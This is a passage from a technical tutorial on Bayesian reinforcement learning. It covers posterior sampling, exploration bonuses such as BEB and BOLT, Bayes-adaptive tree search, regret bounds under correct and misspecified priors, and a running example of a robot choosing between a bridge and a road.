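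Researchers still use the formulation for new problems. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) uses it in language model training to help decide how many attempts the model makes at each practice question. The model's probability of solving a question is unknown and changes during training, and its prior is Beta(1, 1).

### Acting on the posterior mean

The simplest approximation is to plan with the posterior mean, as many agents do. *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2012) calls this myopic because the agent learns from experience but ignores future learning when it plans.

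Under Beta(1, 1), such a robot expects 0.5 from the bridge and 0.6 from the road, so it takes the road. It learns nothing about the bridge from that trip, so it makes the same choice on all 100 trips. If the bridge's true failure rate is 0.05, the robot loses 0.35 per trip, or 35 in total. Under Beta(1, 19), it crosses the bridge on the first trip. This agent explores only if the prior mean makes the unknown option look better than the known one.

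### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling (PSRL) adds randomness in proportion to the agent's uncertainty. In each episode, the agent

1. draws one MDP from the posterior,
2. computes the optimal policy for that MDP,
3. follows this policy until the episode ends, and
4. updates the posterior with the transitions it has seen.

If each trip is an episode, the robot draws a failure rate from the prior before its first trip and crosses the bridge if the rate is below 0.4. The probability of crossing on that trip is therefore the prior probability that the bridge is the better route. This is 0.40 under Beta(1, 1), almost 1 under Beta(1, 19) and about 0.04 under Beta(40, 40).

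Starting from Beta(1, 1), the probability of crossing on the next trip rises to 0.64 if the bridge holds and falls to 0.16 if it fails. These average 0.40, and the average stays at 0.40 on every later trip. The expected number of crossings in 100 trips is therefore 40, and they occur increasingly in the cases where the bridge is better. Under Beta(40, 40), the expected number is about four, while a Bayes-optimal robot makes none.

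Osband and colleagues stress that PSRL is neither Bayes-optimal nor a direct approximation of the Bayes-optimal policy. One difference is that it ignores how much time is left to use what it learns. With a single trip to make, the robot still crosses with probability 0.40 under Beta(1, 1), for an expected reward of 0.56 instead of 0.6. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017), which uses the method's older name, gives the example of a gambler with time for fewer plays than the slot machine has arms, who would do better to stay with the best arm found so far than to keep trying new ones.

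The agent should keep its sampled model for the whole episode. In another example from the tutorial, an agent starts in the middle of a long corridor and does not know which end has the reward. If it draws a new model at every step, it keeps changing direction and takes at least 2^N episodes on average to first reach the reward, where N is the number of steps to either end. If it draws one model per episode, it walks to one end and learns where the reward is after a single episode.

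Despite these limitations, PSRL requires little computation. *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* notes that it takes no more computation than solving one known MDP per episode. PSRL also has strong guarantees when the prior is correct, and Goo and Hong prove that the leading term of its regret grows at the best possible rate.

### Actions that pay little but reveal much

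Suppose the robot can also take a detour that gives a reward of 0.5 and lets it measure the bridge's failure rate exactly. A robot using posterior sampling never takes the detour, because it plans as if the failure rate it draws were certain, and for any such rate the road or the bridge always has a higher expected reward.

A Bayes-optimal robot with a Beta(1, 1) prior and 100 trips takes the detour first, because the detour has the same expected reward as a first crossing and gives the robot much more information. The robot can then always use the better route, which has an expected reward of 0.68 per trip under this prior. The expected total is about 67.8, compared with 60 for always taking the road.

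The tutorial has a more extreme case. One of k actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give none, while an additional action gives at most one half but reveals which of the k is the good one. Posterior sampling tries the k actions one at a time. With k = 100, it gets no reward for an average of 49.5 steps before it finds the good action, while an agent that starts with the revealing action identifies it in one step.

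*VariBAD* (Zintgraf et al., 2019) compares posterior sampling with Bayes-optimal exploration in a small grid world, where the agent has to find a goal in an unknown square. A posterior-sampling agent picks a possible square, takes the shortest path to it and then picks another, so it often crosses squares it has already checked. It needs six episodes to match an agent that knows where the goal is. A Bayes-optimal agent searches systematically and does so from the second episode.

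Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling*, propose a rule that takes information into account without planning over all future beliefs. The agent chooses the action probabilities that minimise the squared expected regret of the next step divided by the information that step is expected to give about which action is best. Under this rule, the robot would take the detour with probability 0.8 and the road with probability 0.2 on the first trip.

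### Bonuses and imagined transitions

Another family of methods plans with the posterior mean but makes unfamiliar actions look better than they are. Bayesian Exploration Bonus (BEB), the algorithm of Kolter and Ng, adds this amount to the reward of every state-action pair:

β / (1 + α₀(s, a))

The designer chooses β. Because α₀ includes the prior's pseudo-counts, a firm prior shrinks the bonus before the agent has any data. With β = 1, the bonus for the bridge is 1/3 under Beta(1, 1), 1/21 under Beta(1, 19) and 1/81 under Beta(40, 40). The road gets no bonus because its outcome is already known.

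The form of the bonus comes from a property of Dirichlet distributions. After one more observation, the absolute changes in the predicted next-state probabilities sum to at most 2/(1 + α₀). This limits how much the agent can gain by learning, so a large enough bonus covers the gain that planning with a fixed belief ignores. Kolter and Ng prove that with β = 2H², BEB is nearly as good as the Bayes-optimal policy on all but a polynomial number of steps. A horizon of 100 gives β = 20,000, but designers use far smaller values in practice.

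Kolter and Ng also prove that any bonus that shrinks faster than one over the square root of the number of visits can leave the agent with a worse policy forever in some MDPs. Their proof uses a choice between a random payoff and a slightly lower fixed one, much like the bridge and the road. With β = 1 and a Beta(1, 1) prior, a failure on the first crossing is enough to cause this. The bridge is then worth about 0.58 to the robot (a posterior mean of 1/3 plus a bonus of 1/4), so it takes the road from then on and the bonus never changes.

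BOLT, the algorithm introduced in *Near-Optimal BRL using Optimistic Local Transitions*, changes the transition probabilities instead of the reward. For each action, the agent picks the next state it would most like to reach and plans as if it had already seen η extra transitions to that state. The probability of the chosen state becomes

(α(s, a, s′) + η) / (α₀(s, a) + η)

With η = 2, the robot's estimate of the probability that the bridge holds rises from 0.5 to 0.75 under Beta(1, 1), but only to 0.51 under Beta(40, 40). Because this estimate is still a probability, it cannot exceed 1 however large η is, whereas BEB's bonus has no such limit.

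BOLT adds the same number of imagined transitions whether the chosen state is likely or nearly impossible. Kawaguchi and Araya-López (2013), in *A Greedy Approximation of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Probably Optimistic Transition Model*, make the number depend on the posterior. Their algorithm, POT, adds

θ = β × (m + σ + 1/√(2β))

transitions, up to a maximum of H, where m and σ are the posterior mean and standard deviation of the probability of reaching that state. With β = 100, the robot imagines about 86 successful crossings under Beta(1, 1) and 63 under Beta(40, 40). For an outcome with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.02, it would imagine only about 10. POT's guarantee is relative to a simplified Bayesian planner that ignores improbable runs of events. The algorithm explores less than BEB or BOLT and relies more on the prior, so it copes less well when the prior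 is badly wrong.

Sorg and colleagues base their bonus directly on the posterior variance, and Kawaguchi and Araya-López call this method VBRB. When the rewards are known, the bonus is

β × √( Σ_s′ Var(P(s′ | s, a)) )

The table compares the robot's first trip under each method. Except for posterior sampling, each number is the value the robot assigns to crossing the bridge, and the robot crosses if that value is above 0.6.

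| Method | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 19) | Beta(40, 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 0.50, road | 0.95, bridge | 0.50, road |
| Posterior sampling | bridge with probability 0.40 | bridge almost surely | bridge with probability 0.04 |
| BEB, β = 1 | 0.83, bridge | 1.00, bridge | 0.51, road |
| BOLT, η = 2 | 0.75, bridge | 0.95, bridge | 0.51, road |
| VBRB, β = 1 | 0.91, bridge | 1.02, bridge | 0.58, road |
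| Bayes-optimal, 100 trips | bridge | bridge | road |

The robot would also cross the bridge under Beta(40, 40) if β were raised above 8.1 in BEB or η above 20 in BOLT. Under Beta(1, 1), the thresholds are 0.3 for β and 0.5 for η.

### Structured priors

With independent Dirichlet priors, VBRB's bonus shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of visits, and the method behaves much like older ones that only count visits. It becomes more useful when the prior links different state-action pairs, because a visit to one pair can then change the variance, and so the bonus, at others. If the designer knows the environment is deterministic, one visit to a pair removes its bonus.

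Sorg and colleagues tested this in the game Hunt the Wumpus. The agent explores a cave of 16 squares that contains a monster and pits, and walking into either ends the game. It can smell the monster and feel a breeze from a pit, but only from neighbouring squares. It has one arrow and earns a reward of 1 for killing the monster, minus a small penalty for every step. All the agents had the correct prior over caves and updated it properly, so they differed only in how they planned.

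The agent with the variance bonus averaged 0.508 per game, while those with count-based bonuses averaged about 0.29 and the posterior-mean agent 0.266. BOSS, an agent that samples several caves and plans as if it could choose among them, averaged only 0.183. It fired its arrow almost at once because it planned as if it were in a cave where the monster stood in the line of fire. With large count-based bonuses, the agent spent most of its time on safe but useless actions such as turning in circles, since the bonus rewarded rarely tried actions whether or not they could reveal anything about the cave. Even the variance agent sometimes searched for more pits after it had found the monster.

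A structured prior can also make exploration almost unnecessary. In the chain problem, a standard test, an agent can move along five states towards a large reward or return to the start for a small one, and it sometimes slips and does the opposite. *Near-Optimal BRL using Optimistic Local Transitions* gives these average total rewards over 1,000 steps:

| Method | One slip probability for all actions | One per action | Independent Dirichlet priors |
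|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 366.1 | 354.9 | 230.2 |
| BEB, β = 1 | 365.9 | 362.5 | 343.0 |
| BEB, β = 150 | 366.5 | 297.5 | 165.2 |
| BOLT, η = 7 | 367.9 | 367.0 | 289.6 |
| BOLT, η = 150 | 366.6 | 358.3 | 278.7 |

On this scale, the best policy for the true dynamics earns about 368. If the agent knows that a single slip probability applies everywhere, it learns about every state from every step, and even the agent that never explores on purpose does nearly as well as possible. With independent priors, the choice of method and parameter makes a big difference. Sorg and colleagues report the equivalent of 308 for the posterior-mean agent with independent priors, so the size of the gap depends on details of the setup.

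The posterior variance can also direct exploration when the agent has no reward to maximise and only needs an accurate model. *Bayesian κ-Explorer for Minimax Model Estimation in MDPs* (Gu, Mitra and Javidi, 2026) uses the fact that the expected squared error of the posterior mean equals the total posterior variance. With Dirichlet priors, the agent can calculate this variance from its counts.

### Tree search over beliefs

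*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* points out that sophisticated prior knowledge is hard to turn into a bonus. Its algorithm, Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning (BAMCP), only needs to draw samples from the posterior. Before each real action, it simulates many possible futures and stores the results in a tree, in which each node stands for a history of actions and outcomes. Each simulation has four steps:

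1. Draw one transition model from the current posterior.
2. Move down the tree. At each node, take the action with the highest value of Q + c√(log N / N_a), where Q is the action's average simulated reward so far, N counts the visits to the node, N_a counts how often the action was chosen there, and c is a constant. Use the sampled model to generate the next state.
3. On leaving the tree, add a new node and continue with a simple default policy to estimate the remaining reward.
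4. Update the averages for all the actions taken in the tree.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average.

BAMCP doesn't apply Bayes' rule inside the search tree, because the sampled failure rates in the simulations that reach a node already follow the posterior at that node. Suppose the robot draws the bridge's failure rate from Beta(1, 1) for each simulation. A simulation that draws 0.1 reaches the node "the bridge held" with probability 0.9, while one that draws 0.9 reaches it with probability 0.1. Among the simulations that reach this node, the failure rates therefore follow Beta(1, 2), the posterior after one successful crossing. According to *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014), K simulations need about K posterior samples and a single belief update, whereas earlier methods had to update beliefs throughout the tree.

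BAMCP converges to the Bayes-optimal policy with enough simulations, but has no guarantee when the number is limited. It scored 32.7 on a grid of 100 squares with at most one second of planning per step, while BEB scored 10. In a maze with 1.5 seconds per step, BAMCP scored 965 and BEB scored 185. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* extends the method to goals that specify an order of events, in discrete or continuous state spaces.

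Neural networks can do much of this work in advance. The agent in *VariBAD* trains on many related tasks. One network learns to compress the agent's experience of a new task into an approximate posterior over a short description of that task, and another learns to act on this belief, so the agent doesn't need to plan during the task. Its designer sets the prior by choosing the training tasks. In the grid world with the hidden goal, the agent matched the best possible performance from the third episode, one episode later than the Bayes-optimal agent. *VariBASed* (De Vries, He and colleagues, 2026) combines such learned beliefs with planning by simulation, and reports that its agent needs less data and computing time than earlier methods. It is less clear how close such agents come to Bayes-optimal behaviour on harder problems. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that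 nobody has demonstrated or proved this for *VariBAD* on more complex sets of tasks.

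## How much regret follows from a correct prior?

Posterior sampling (PSRL) does not plan its actions to gain information, but a short argument bounds its Bayesian regret when the environment is drawn from the agent's prior.

### The posterior-sampling identity

Write μ for the true MDP, μ_k for the MDP that the agent samples in episode k, and π_k for the optimal policy for μ_k. As before, U(π, μ) is a policy's expected reward and U⋆(μ) the highest possible. Since U⋆(μ_k) = U(π_k, μ_k), the regret in episode k splits into two parts:

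U⋆(μ) − U(π_k, μ) = [ U⋆(μ) − U⋆(μ_k) ] + [ U(π_k, μ_k) − U(π_k, μ) ]

Suppose that μ was drawn from the agent's prior. Given everything that happened before episode k, μ then has the posterior distribution. The agent drew μ_k from the same posterior, so the optimal values of the two MDPs have the same average, and the first bracket is zero on average:

E[ U⋆(μ) − U(π_k, μ) | history ] = E[ U(π_k, μ_k) − U(π_k, μ) | history ]

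Osband and colleagues proved this for reinforcement learning, using an observation from Russo and Van Roy's bandit paper, *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013). The left side depends on the unknown MDP's best policy, which the agent may never try, while the right side involves only the policy the agent is about to follow.

On the robot's first trip under Beta(1, 1), the better route has an average value of 0.68 and posterior sampling earns 0.56 on average, so the expected regret is 0.12. The identity gives the same figure. The robot takes the road with probability 0.6, and the road is worth 0.6 in both the sampled and the true MDP, so the difference is zero. The robot draws a failure rate below 0.4 with probability 0.4 and then crosses the bridge, which is worth 0.8 on average in the sampled MDP but only 0.5 in the true one. The expected difference is therefore 0.4 × 0.3 =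 0.12. The robot also loses reward when it takes the road and the bridge is better, but the right side of the identity counts the whole loss in the crossings, which are the trips that give the robot information about the bridge.

The first bracket does not cancel under a wrong prior. Suppose the bridge's failure rate is 0.05 and the robot's prior is Beta(40, 40). The better route is worth 0.95 in the true MDP but only about 0.60 on average in the sampled one, so the first bracket is 0.35 instead of zero. The expected regret on the first trip is about 0.34, while the right side of the identity is about −0.01.

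### From model errors to a bound

The remaining difference, between the values of π_k in the two MDPs, is a sum of one-step errors. Osband and colleagues follow the agent through the true MDP and add up, at each step, the error in the sampled reward and the error

Σ [ P_k(s′) − P(s′) ] V_k(s′)

Here P_k and P are the sampled and true next-state probabilities for the current state-action pair, and V_k(s′) is the value of the next state in the sampled MDP. Only the pairs the agent visits contribute, and the data from those visits reduce later errors.

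After n visits to a state-action pair, the true transition probabilities are within about √(S/n) of the observed frequencies with high probability, where S is the number of states and distance is the sum of absolute differences. This holds for any fixed MDP, without a prior. It also holds for the sampled MDP's probabilities, but only because the sampled MDP has the same distribution as the true one given the history, so the proof relies on the correct prior a second time. Under a wrong prior, the sampled probabilities can stay far from the observed frequencies for a long time.

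No value exceeds the horizon H, so the nth visit to a state-action pair adds at most about H√(S/n) to the regret. Summing 1/√n over N visits to one pair gives about 2√N. With S states and A actions there are SA pairs, and the total over T steps is largest when the agent visits them equally often, which gives about 2√(SAT). Multiplying by H√S gives a regret bound of order HS√(AT), up to logarithmic factors.

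The agent never computes the confidence sets used in this proof. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* shows that, for bandits, the proof works with any valid sequence of confidence bounds. *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* extends the point to MDPs by comparing PSRL with optimistic algorithms, which plan for the most favourable MDP in a confidence set. If an optimistic algorithm has a regret bound proved in the standard way, PSRL's Bayesian regret is at most about twice that bound, even if the optimistic algorithm would take too long to run.

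### Thirteen years of sharper bounds

The table gives the main results for K episodes of H steps (T = HK), omitting constants, logarithms and lower-order terms. The last column gives the best rate any algorithm can guarantee.

| Work | Prior | Transition probabilities | Bound | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osband and colleagues, 2013 | any | same at every step | S√(AH³K) | √(SAH²K) |
| *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* | independent Dirichlet | same at every step | √(SAH³K) | √(SAH²K) |
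| Goo and Hong, 2026 | any | same at every step | √(SAH²K) | √(SAH²K) |
| Goo and Hong, 2026 | any | may differ between steps | √(SAH³K) | √(SAH³K) |

The second and fourth rows have the same formula but concern different problems. If the transition probabilities can change from one step of the episode to the next, the agent has H times as many to learn, and the best possible rate is worse by a factor of √H.

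The 2013 bound is loose in S because it limits the error in every next-state probability at once, although the agent only needs the average value of the next state. Suppose there are 100 equally likely next states and the agent has 400 observations. The expected error in the estimated average value is at most 0.025H if the value function is fixed in advance, but about 0.19H if it is chosen after seeing the data to make the error as large as possible.

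*Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* removed the extra factor of √S using a property of Dirichlet distributions, so its proof needs an independent Dirichlet prior for each state-action pair. It conjectured that the remaining factor of √H could also be removed, and its experiments supported this. They used a chain of N states with N steps per episode, in which only the policy of always moving right earns a positive expected reward. The number of episodes needed to learn this policy would grow as N³ under the conjectured rate and as N⁴ under the proved bound, and the measured growth was close to N³. The result is encouraging, but it does not test an average over the prior, because the chains were chosen to be hard and were not typical of the agent's uniform Dirichlet prior.

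In 2013, Osband and colleagues tested PSRL on random MDPs drawn from the agent's own prior, each with ten states and five actions. Over 10,000 steps in episodes of 20, PSRL had a total regret of about 10,400, compared with 59,200 for the optimistic algorithm UCRL2. In River Swim, PSRL's regret was 69 and UCRL2's was 1,260.

### The minimax rate for any joint prior

In September 2026, Goo and Hong proved that unmodified PSRL attains the best possible rate, with no assumption that the prior treats state-action pairs, steps or rewards as independent. Their bound, for transition probabilities that may differ between steps, is

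Bayesian regret ≤ C √(SAH³K β L) + C S²AH² β L

where C is a constant that does not depend on the problem, and β = log(c₀S²AHK²) and L = 2 + log K are logarithmic factors, with another constant c₀.

The difficulty is that the agent computes V_k from the same sampled MDP that supplies P_k. An error in the sampled probabilities can therefore also change the value function that multiplies it, and V_k does not count as fixed in advance. Goo and Hong get around this by inserting the observed frequencies, P̂, between the sampled and true probabilities. With sums over next states left out of the notation, the transition error becomes

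(P_k − P)V_k = (P_k − P̂)V_k + (P̂ − P)V + (P̂ − P)(V_k − V)

where V is the optimal value function of the true MDP. The term (P̂ − P)V pairs the true MDP with its own value function. That function is fixed once the MDP is fixed, so the small error for a fixed function applies. The term (P_k − P̂)V_k does the same for the sampled MDP, and its error is small because the sampled and true MDPs have the same distribution given the history.

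These two terms produce the leading part of the bound. Each visit adds an error of about √(variance/n), where the variance is that of the next state's value. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of these errors is at most the square root of the product of the sum of 1/n and the sum of the variances. There are SAH combinations of state, action and step, so the sum of 1/n is about SAH log K. The variances within one episode add up to about H², because the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and H. Over K episodes they add up to about H²K, so the bound is √(SAH³K), apart from logarithmic factors. Earlier proofs allowed a variance of H² at every step, which made their bounds larger by a factor of √H.

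The last term, (P̂ − P)(V_k − V), still needs a bound for all value functions at once, which costs an extra √S. But V_k − V shrinks as the agent learns. Goo and Hong show that its total variance in an episode is at most 2H times the sum of the one-step errors and the regret, so it is small whenever those are small. The term then enters the proof through an inequality of the form

R ≤ a + √(bR)

where R stands for the regret, a is the leading part and b is of order S²AH². Since √(bR) is at most (b + R)/2, it follows that R ≤ 2a + b. The extra factor of √S therefore affects only the additive term S²AH², which does not grow with K except through logarithms.

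### What "any prior" means

The theorem covers priors over a short list of candidate models, priors that link two bridges by the same builder, and priors that rule out almost all conceivable dynamics. It does not require the posterior to have a convenient form or the agent to visit every state. But it assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that the dynamics stay the same from one episode to the next, and that the agent samples from the exact posterior and plans exactly for the sampled MDP. The theorem does not limit how often the agent breaks a safety constraint while learning.

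The theorem's most important condition is that the environment is drawn from the same prior the agent uses. It is therefore not a worst-case guarantee, even though it holds for every prior. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that a fixed policy's worst-case regret equals its largest Bayesian regret, but PSRL's behaviour changes with its prior. If the prior puts all its weight on one MDP and the environment is drawn from it, the agent already knows the dynamics and has no regret. This result does not bound the regret of an agent with a different prior in the same MDP.

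Belomestny and colleagues note that a bound on regret averaged over the prior still allows for hard MDPs in which PSRL learns slowly. They list modified algorithms, such as OPSRL and Bayes-UCBVI, that combine posterior sampling with optimism and have tight worst-case bounds.

A minimax bound also doesn't show how close PSRL comes to the Bayes-optimal policy under a particular prior. For bandits whose actions have independent priors, *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (2026) shows that posterior sampling chooses a suboptimal action at most twice as often, in expectation, as any other policy. On its first trip under Beta(1, 1), for example, the robot with posterior sampling picks the worse route with probability 0.48, while a robot that takes the road does so with probability 0.40. The result counts every mistake equally, regardless of how much reward is lost.

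### A worked bound

Take S = 5, A = 2 and H = 10, and set the constants and logarithms to one. Goo and Hong's bound is then

√(5 × 2 × 10³ × K) + 5² × 2 × 10² = 100√K + 5,000

With rewards between 0 and 1, the agent cannot lose more than 10 per episode, so the bound is informative only if it is below 10K.

| Episodes K | Leading term | Additive term | Bound | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
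| 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| 780 | 2,793 | 5,000 | 7,793 | 7,800 |
| 2,500 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 25,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 105,000 | 10,000,000 |

The bound becomes informative at 780 episodes, but would become informative just after 100 without the additive term. The leading term exceeds the additive term after S³AH = 2,500 episodes. After 10,000 episodes, the bound on average regret is 1.5 per episode.

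Ignoring logarithms makes a large difference here. If β and L take their actual values and only C and c₀ are set to one, the bound becomes informative after about 370,000 episodes. The theorem is useful for describing how regret grows with the size of the problem, but much less useful for predicting how long a particular agent will take to learn. In the River Swim experiment, with six states, two actions and 500 episodes of 20 steps, PSRL's regret was 69. For dynamics that are the same at every step, the leading term of the bound is about 1,550, even with constants and logarithms set to one.

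Osband and colleagues show that if the prior gives a set of MDPs total probability w, the average regret within that set is at most the Bayesian regret divided by w. For a set with probability 1%, the leading term in the example rises to 10,000√K, which is below 10K only after a million episodes. A Dirichlet prior gives each individual MDP probability zero, so the argument provides no bound for any particular MDP.

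### What an informative prior is worth

The minimax bound is the same for a vague prior and for one that almost identifies the environment. An example that Goo and Hong use for another purpose shows how much the difference between such priors can matter. In each episode, the agent moves at random to one of A intermediate states. From that state, one action leads to a reward of 1 and the others lead to no reward.

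Suppose there are 16 intermediate states and 16 actions. If the right action in each state is independent and could be any of the 16, PSRL tries the candidates one by one and fails 7.5 times per state on average, for a total regret of 120 in the long run. If the agent knows that the same action is right in every state, it has to find that action only once, and the total falls to 7.5. If instead it knows that the right action in each state is independently one of the first two, it fails 0.5 times per state on average, for a total of 8.

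The last two priors save almost the same amount of regret, though they leave very different amounts of uncertainty. Identifying the shared action among 16 possibilities takes 4 bits, while the independent choices between two actions total 16 bits. But a failure rules out only one candidate for the shared action, whereas a single visit to a state is enough to resolve an independent choice. The regret a prior saves therefore depends both on what remains unknown and on how quickly the agent can learn it.

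### A bound that contains the prior's variance

Li and Luo (2024), in *Prior-dependent analysis of posterior sampling reinforcement learning with function approximation*, prove a bound in which the prior appears explicitly. They study linear mixture MDPs, in which the transition probabilities at each step are a weighted combination of d known basis functions and only the weights are unknown. If Γ_h is the covariance matrix of the weights at step h under the prior, then

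Bayesian regret ≤ √( 2dH³K Σ_h log det(I + KΓ_h) )

The proof starts from the posterior-sampling identity, that the sampled and true weights have the same distribution given the history. The posterior variance of the weights therefore limits the expected difference between their predictions of the next state's value. Li and Luo then show that each observation reduces this variance on average. A surprising observation can increase it, as one failure did for the robot with the Beta(1, 19) prior, but under a correct prior such observations are rare enough that the average still falls.

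Suppose there are ten steps, and the dynamics at each step mix two known transition models, with an unknown weight q on one and 1 − q on the other. If q has prior variance v at every step and the basis functions are scaled as the theorem requires, the bound is 2H²√(K log(1 + 4Kv)).

| Prior for q | 100 episodes | 10,000 episodes | 1,000,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 3,760 | 57,000 | 713,000 |
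| Standard deviation 0.01 | 396 | 25,400 | 490,000 |
| Standard deviation 0.001 | 40 | 4,000 | 254,000 |
| Largest possible regret | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |

When Kv is small, the bound is proportional to the prior's standard deviation, so reducing the standard deviation by a factor of ten reduces the bound by about the same factor. Once K is much larger than 1/v, the bound depends on the prior only logarithmically, because the agent has by then learned most of the information the prior could have provided.

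The theorem assumes that the weights at different steps are independent and, for simplicity, that the rewards are known. Goo and Hong's result for the same class of problems drops the independence assumption. Their bound grows as d√(H³K), which is a factor of √H better than Li and Luo's prior-free rate, but it does not include the prior's variance. As evidence that informative priors help in practice, Li and Luo cite an earlier paper in which a prior from a model trained on recorded game frames made exploration in video games much more efficient.

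### Causal graph priors

A doctor who wants to use such an agent to choose treatments, for example, would find it hard to specify a covariance matrix, but may well know that blood pressure depends on its earlier value and on a certain drug. *Exploiting Causal Graph Priors with Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2023) presents C-PSRL, an algorithm that lets the designer state a prior as a list of such dependencies. The state and action consist of separate features, and each feature of the next state depends on at most Z features of the current state and action, called its parents. The designer lists some of the parents, and C-PSRL has to learn the rest.

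C-PSRL starts with a distribution over all the graphs that contain the known dependencies and respect the limit Z, and with a prior over transition probabilities for each graph. Each episode works as in PSRL, except that the algorithm first samples a graph, then samples transition probabilities that fit it, and afterwards updates both distributions. Apart from logarithms, its Bayesian regret is at most of order

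( H^(5/2) N^(1+Z/2) d_Y + √(H 2^(d_X − η)) ) √K

Here d_X is the number of state and action features, d_Y is the number of state features, N is the number of values each can take, and η is the smallest number of known parents for any state feature. The first term is the regret from learning the transition probabilities when the graph is known, and the second is the regret from learning the graph. Knowing one more parent of every state feature divides the second term by √2.

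In their first experiment, Mutti and colleagues drew random problems from the prior. Each problem had nine binary features, six of them state features, and they told the agent at least two parents of each state feature. Over 500 episodes, C-PSRL had much less regret than PSRL with an uninformative prior, and not much more than a version that knew the whole graph. They also tested C-PSRL and PSRL on a task in which a taxi has to collect and deliver a passenger. On a 3 × 3 grid, both algorithms eventually found a good policy. On a 5 × 5 grid, C-PSRL found one efficiently, while PSRL's regret was still growing linearly after 400 episodes.

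The theorem does not explain these gains. For the random problems, where Z = 5 and H = 100, the first term of the bound is about 6.8 million with constants and logarithms set to one. The second term is 113 with two known parents per feature and 226 with none, so knowing the dependencies hardly changes the bound. Goo and Hong's bound for ordinary PSRL on the same problem, with 64 states and eight actions, has a leading term of only about 2,300√K, even though ordinary PSRL did much worse in the experiment. The theory indicates that prior knowledge should reduce regret, but so far the size of the benefit is known only from experiments on small problems.

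C-PSRL also requires the limit Z and an exact planner, and exact planning is intractable for large problems of this kind. Every dependency in the designer's list must be real, because the algorithm excludes any graph that lacks one of them. Mutti and colleagues leave the effect of a misspecified prior to future work.

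## How much regret does a wrong prior add?

The regret bounds for posterior sampling assume that the environment is drawn from the agent's own prior, β₀. If it is drawn from a different distribution, β, the extra regret depends on how much β differs from β₀. The largest ratio between the two distributions and a distance between them are two ways to measure this difference, and they give bounds that are useful in different situations.

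### The change-of-measure bound

Suppose that β never gives an MDP more than C times the probability that β₀ gives it. Write R(μ) for the agent's total regret in the MDP μ. Regret is never negative, so

Σ β(μ) R(μ) = Σ [β(μ) / β₀(μ)] β₀(μ) R(μ) ≤ C Σ β₀(μ) R(μ)

The left side is the agent's Bayesian regret under the true distribution. The right side is C times the Bayesian regret it would have if its prior were correct. The argument works for any algorithm because the agent's behaviour in a given MDP does not depend on how common that MDP is. Multiplying any Bayesian regret bound, such as Goo and Hong's, by C therefore gives a bound for an agent with a wrong prior.

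If the environment is one particular MDP to which the agent gave probability 0.01, then C = 1/0.01 = 100. Suppose the bridge either always holds or always fails, and the robot gives a weight of 0.01 to "always holds". With posterior sampling, it crosses with probability 0.01 on each trip until its first crossing, which tells it which kind of bridge it has. If the bridge always holds, the robot takes the road 99 times on average before it first crosses, and loses 0.4 each time, or 39.6 in total. If the bridge always fails, it loses 0.6 once. Over a long series of trips, its Bayesian regret under its own prior is

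0.01 × 39.6 + 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.99

The bound for a bridge that always holds is 100 times the Bayesian regret, or 99, which is 2.5 times the actual regret of 39.6. It is too high because it is calculated as if all of the Bayesian regret came from bridges that hold, although 60% comes from bridges that fail. With only 100 trips, the actual regret is 25.1 and the bound is 62.8, more than the 40 the robot could lose by never crossing.

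The ratio depends strongly on whether the prior is too vague or too firm. If true failure rates follow Beta(40, 40) and the robot's prior is the vaguer Beta(1, 1), C is about 7.1, so the bound grows by a factor of about seven at most. If the two distributions are swapped, the prior's density falls to zero at failure rates of 0 and 1, so C is infinite and there is no finite bound.

### Adding a distance instead

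A bound can remain finite even if the prior rules out the true dynamics. Total variation distance, written TV(β, β₀), is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event, so it never exceeds 1. Let H now count all the decisions the agent makes while it learns, not just those in one episode, and let B be the most it can lose on one decision. Total regret then lies between 0 and HB, and replacing β₀ by β changes its average by at most HB × TV(β, β₀):

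Bayesian regret under β ≤ Bayesian regret under β₀ + HB × TV(β, β₀)

A similar result appears in work on exploration with sequence models, which predict the next outcome from earlier ones. Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, bound the regret of any policy by its regret in an environment simulated by the model, plus a penalty for the model's prediction errors. An agent with a wrong prior is a special case. For posterior sampling in a bandit with A actions, T steps, rewards between 0 and 1 and independent priors for the actions, they obtain

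average regret per step ≤ √(A log A / (2T)) + √(A × KL / 2)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true prior for an action and the agent's prior for it. The first term is the bound for a correct prior, and it shrinks as the agent gains experience. The second term does not depend on T. With two actions and a divergence of 0.0001, it is 0.01 per step. The total bound is then about 9.3 after 100 steps, of which the wrong prior contributes 1. After about 7,000 steps, the penalty for the wrong prior becomes the larger of the two terms.

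### How much reward would the right prior have earned?

The bounds so far compare the agent with a rival that knows the true dynamics. One can also compare it with an agent that runs the same algorithm with the correct prior. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, prove that for Thompson sampling, the older name for posterior sampling in bandits,

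| U(TS with β, β) − U(TS with β₀, β) | ≤ 2H² × TV(β, β₀) × B

Here U is the expected total reward when the environment comes from β, and B is the largest possible difference between the average rewards of two actions. The priors can have any form, and the number of actions does not matter.

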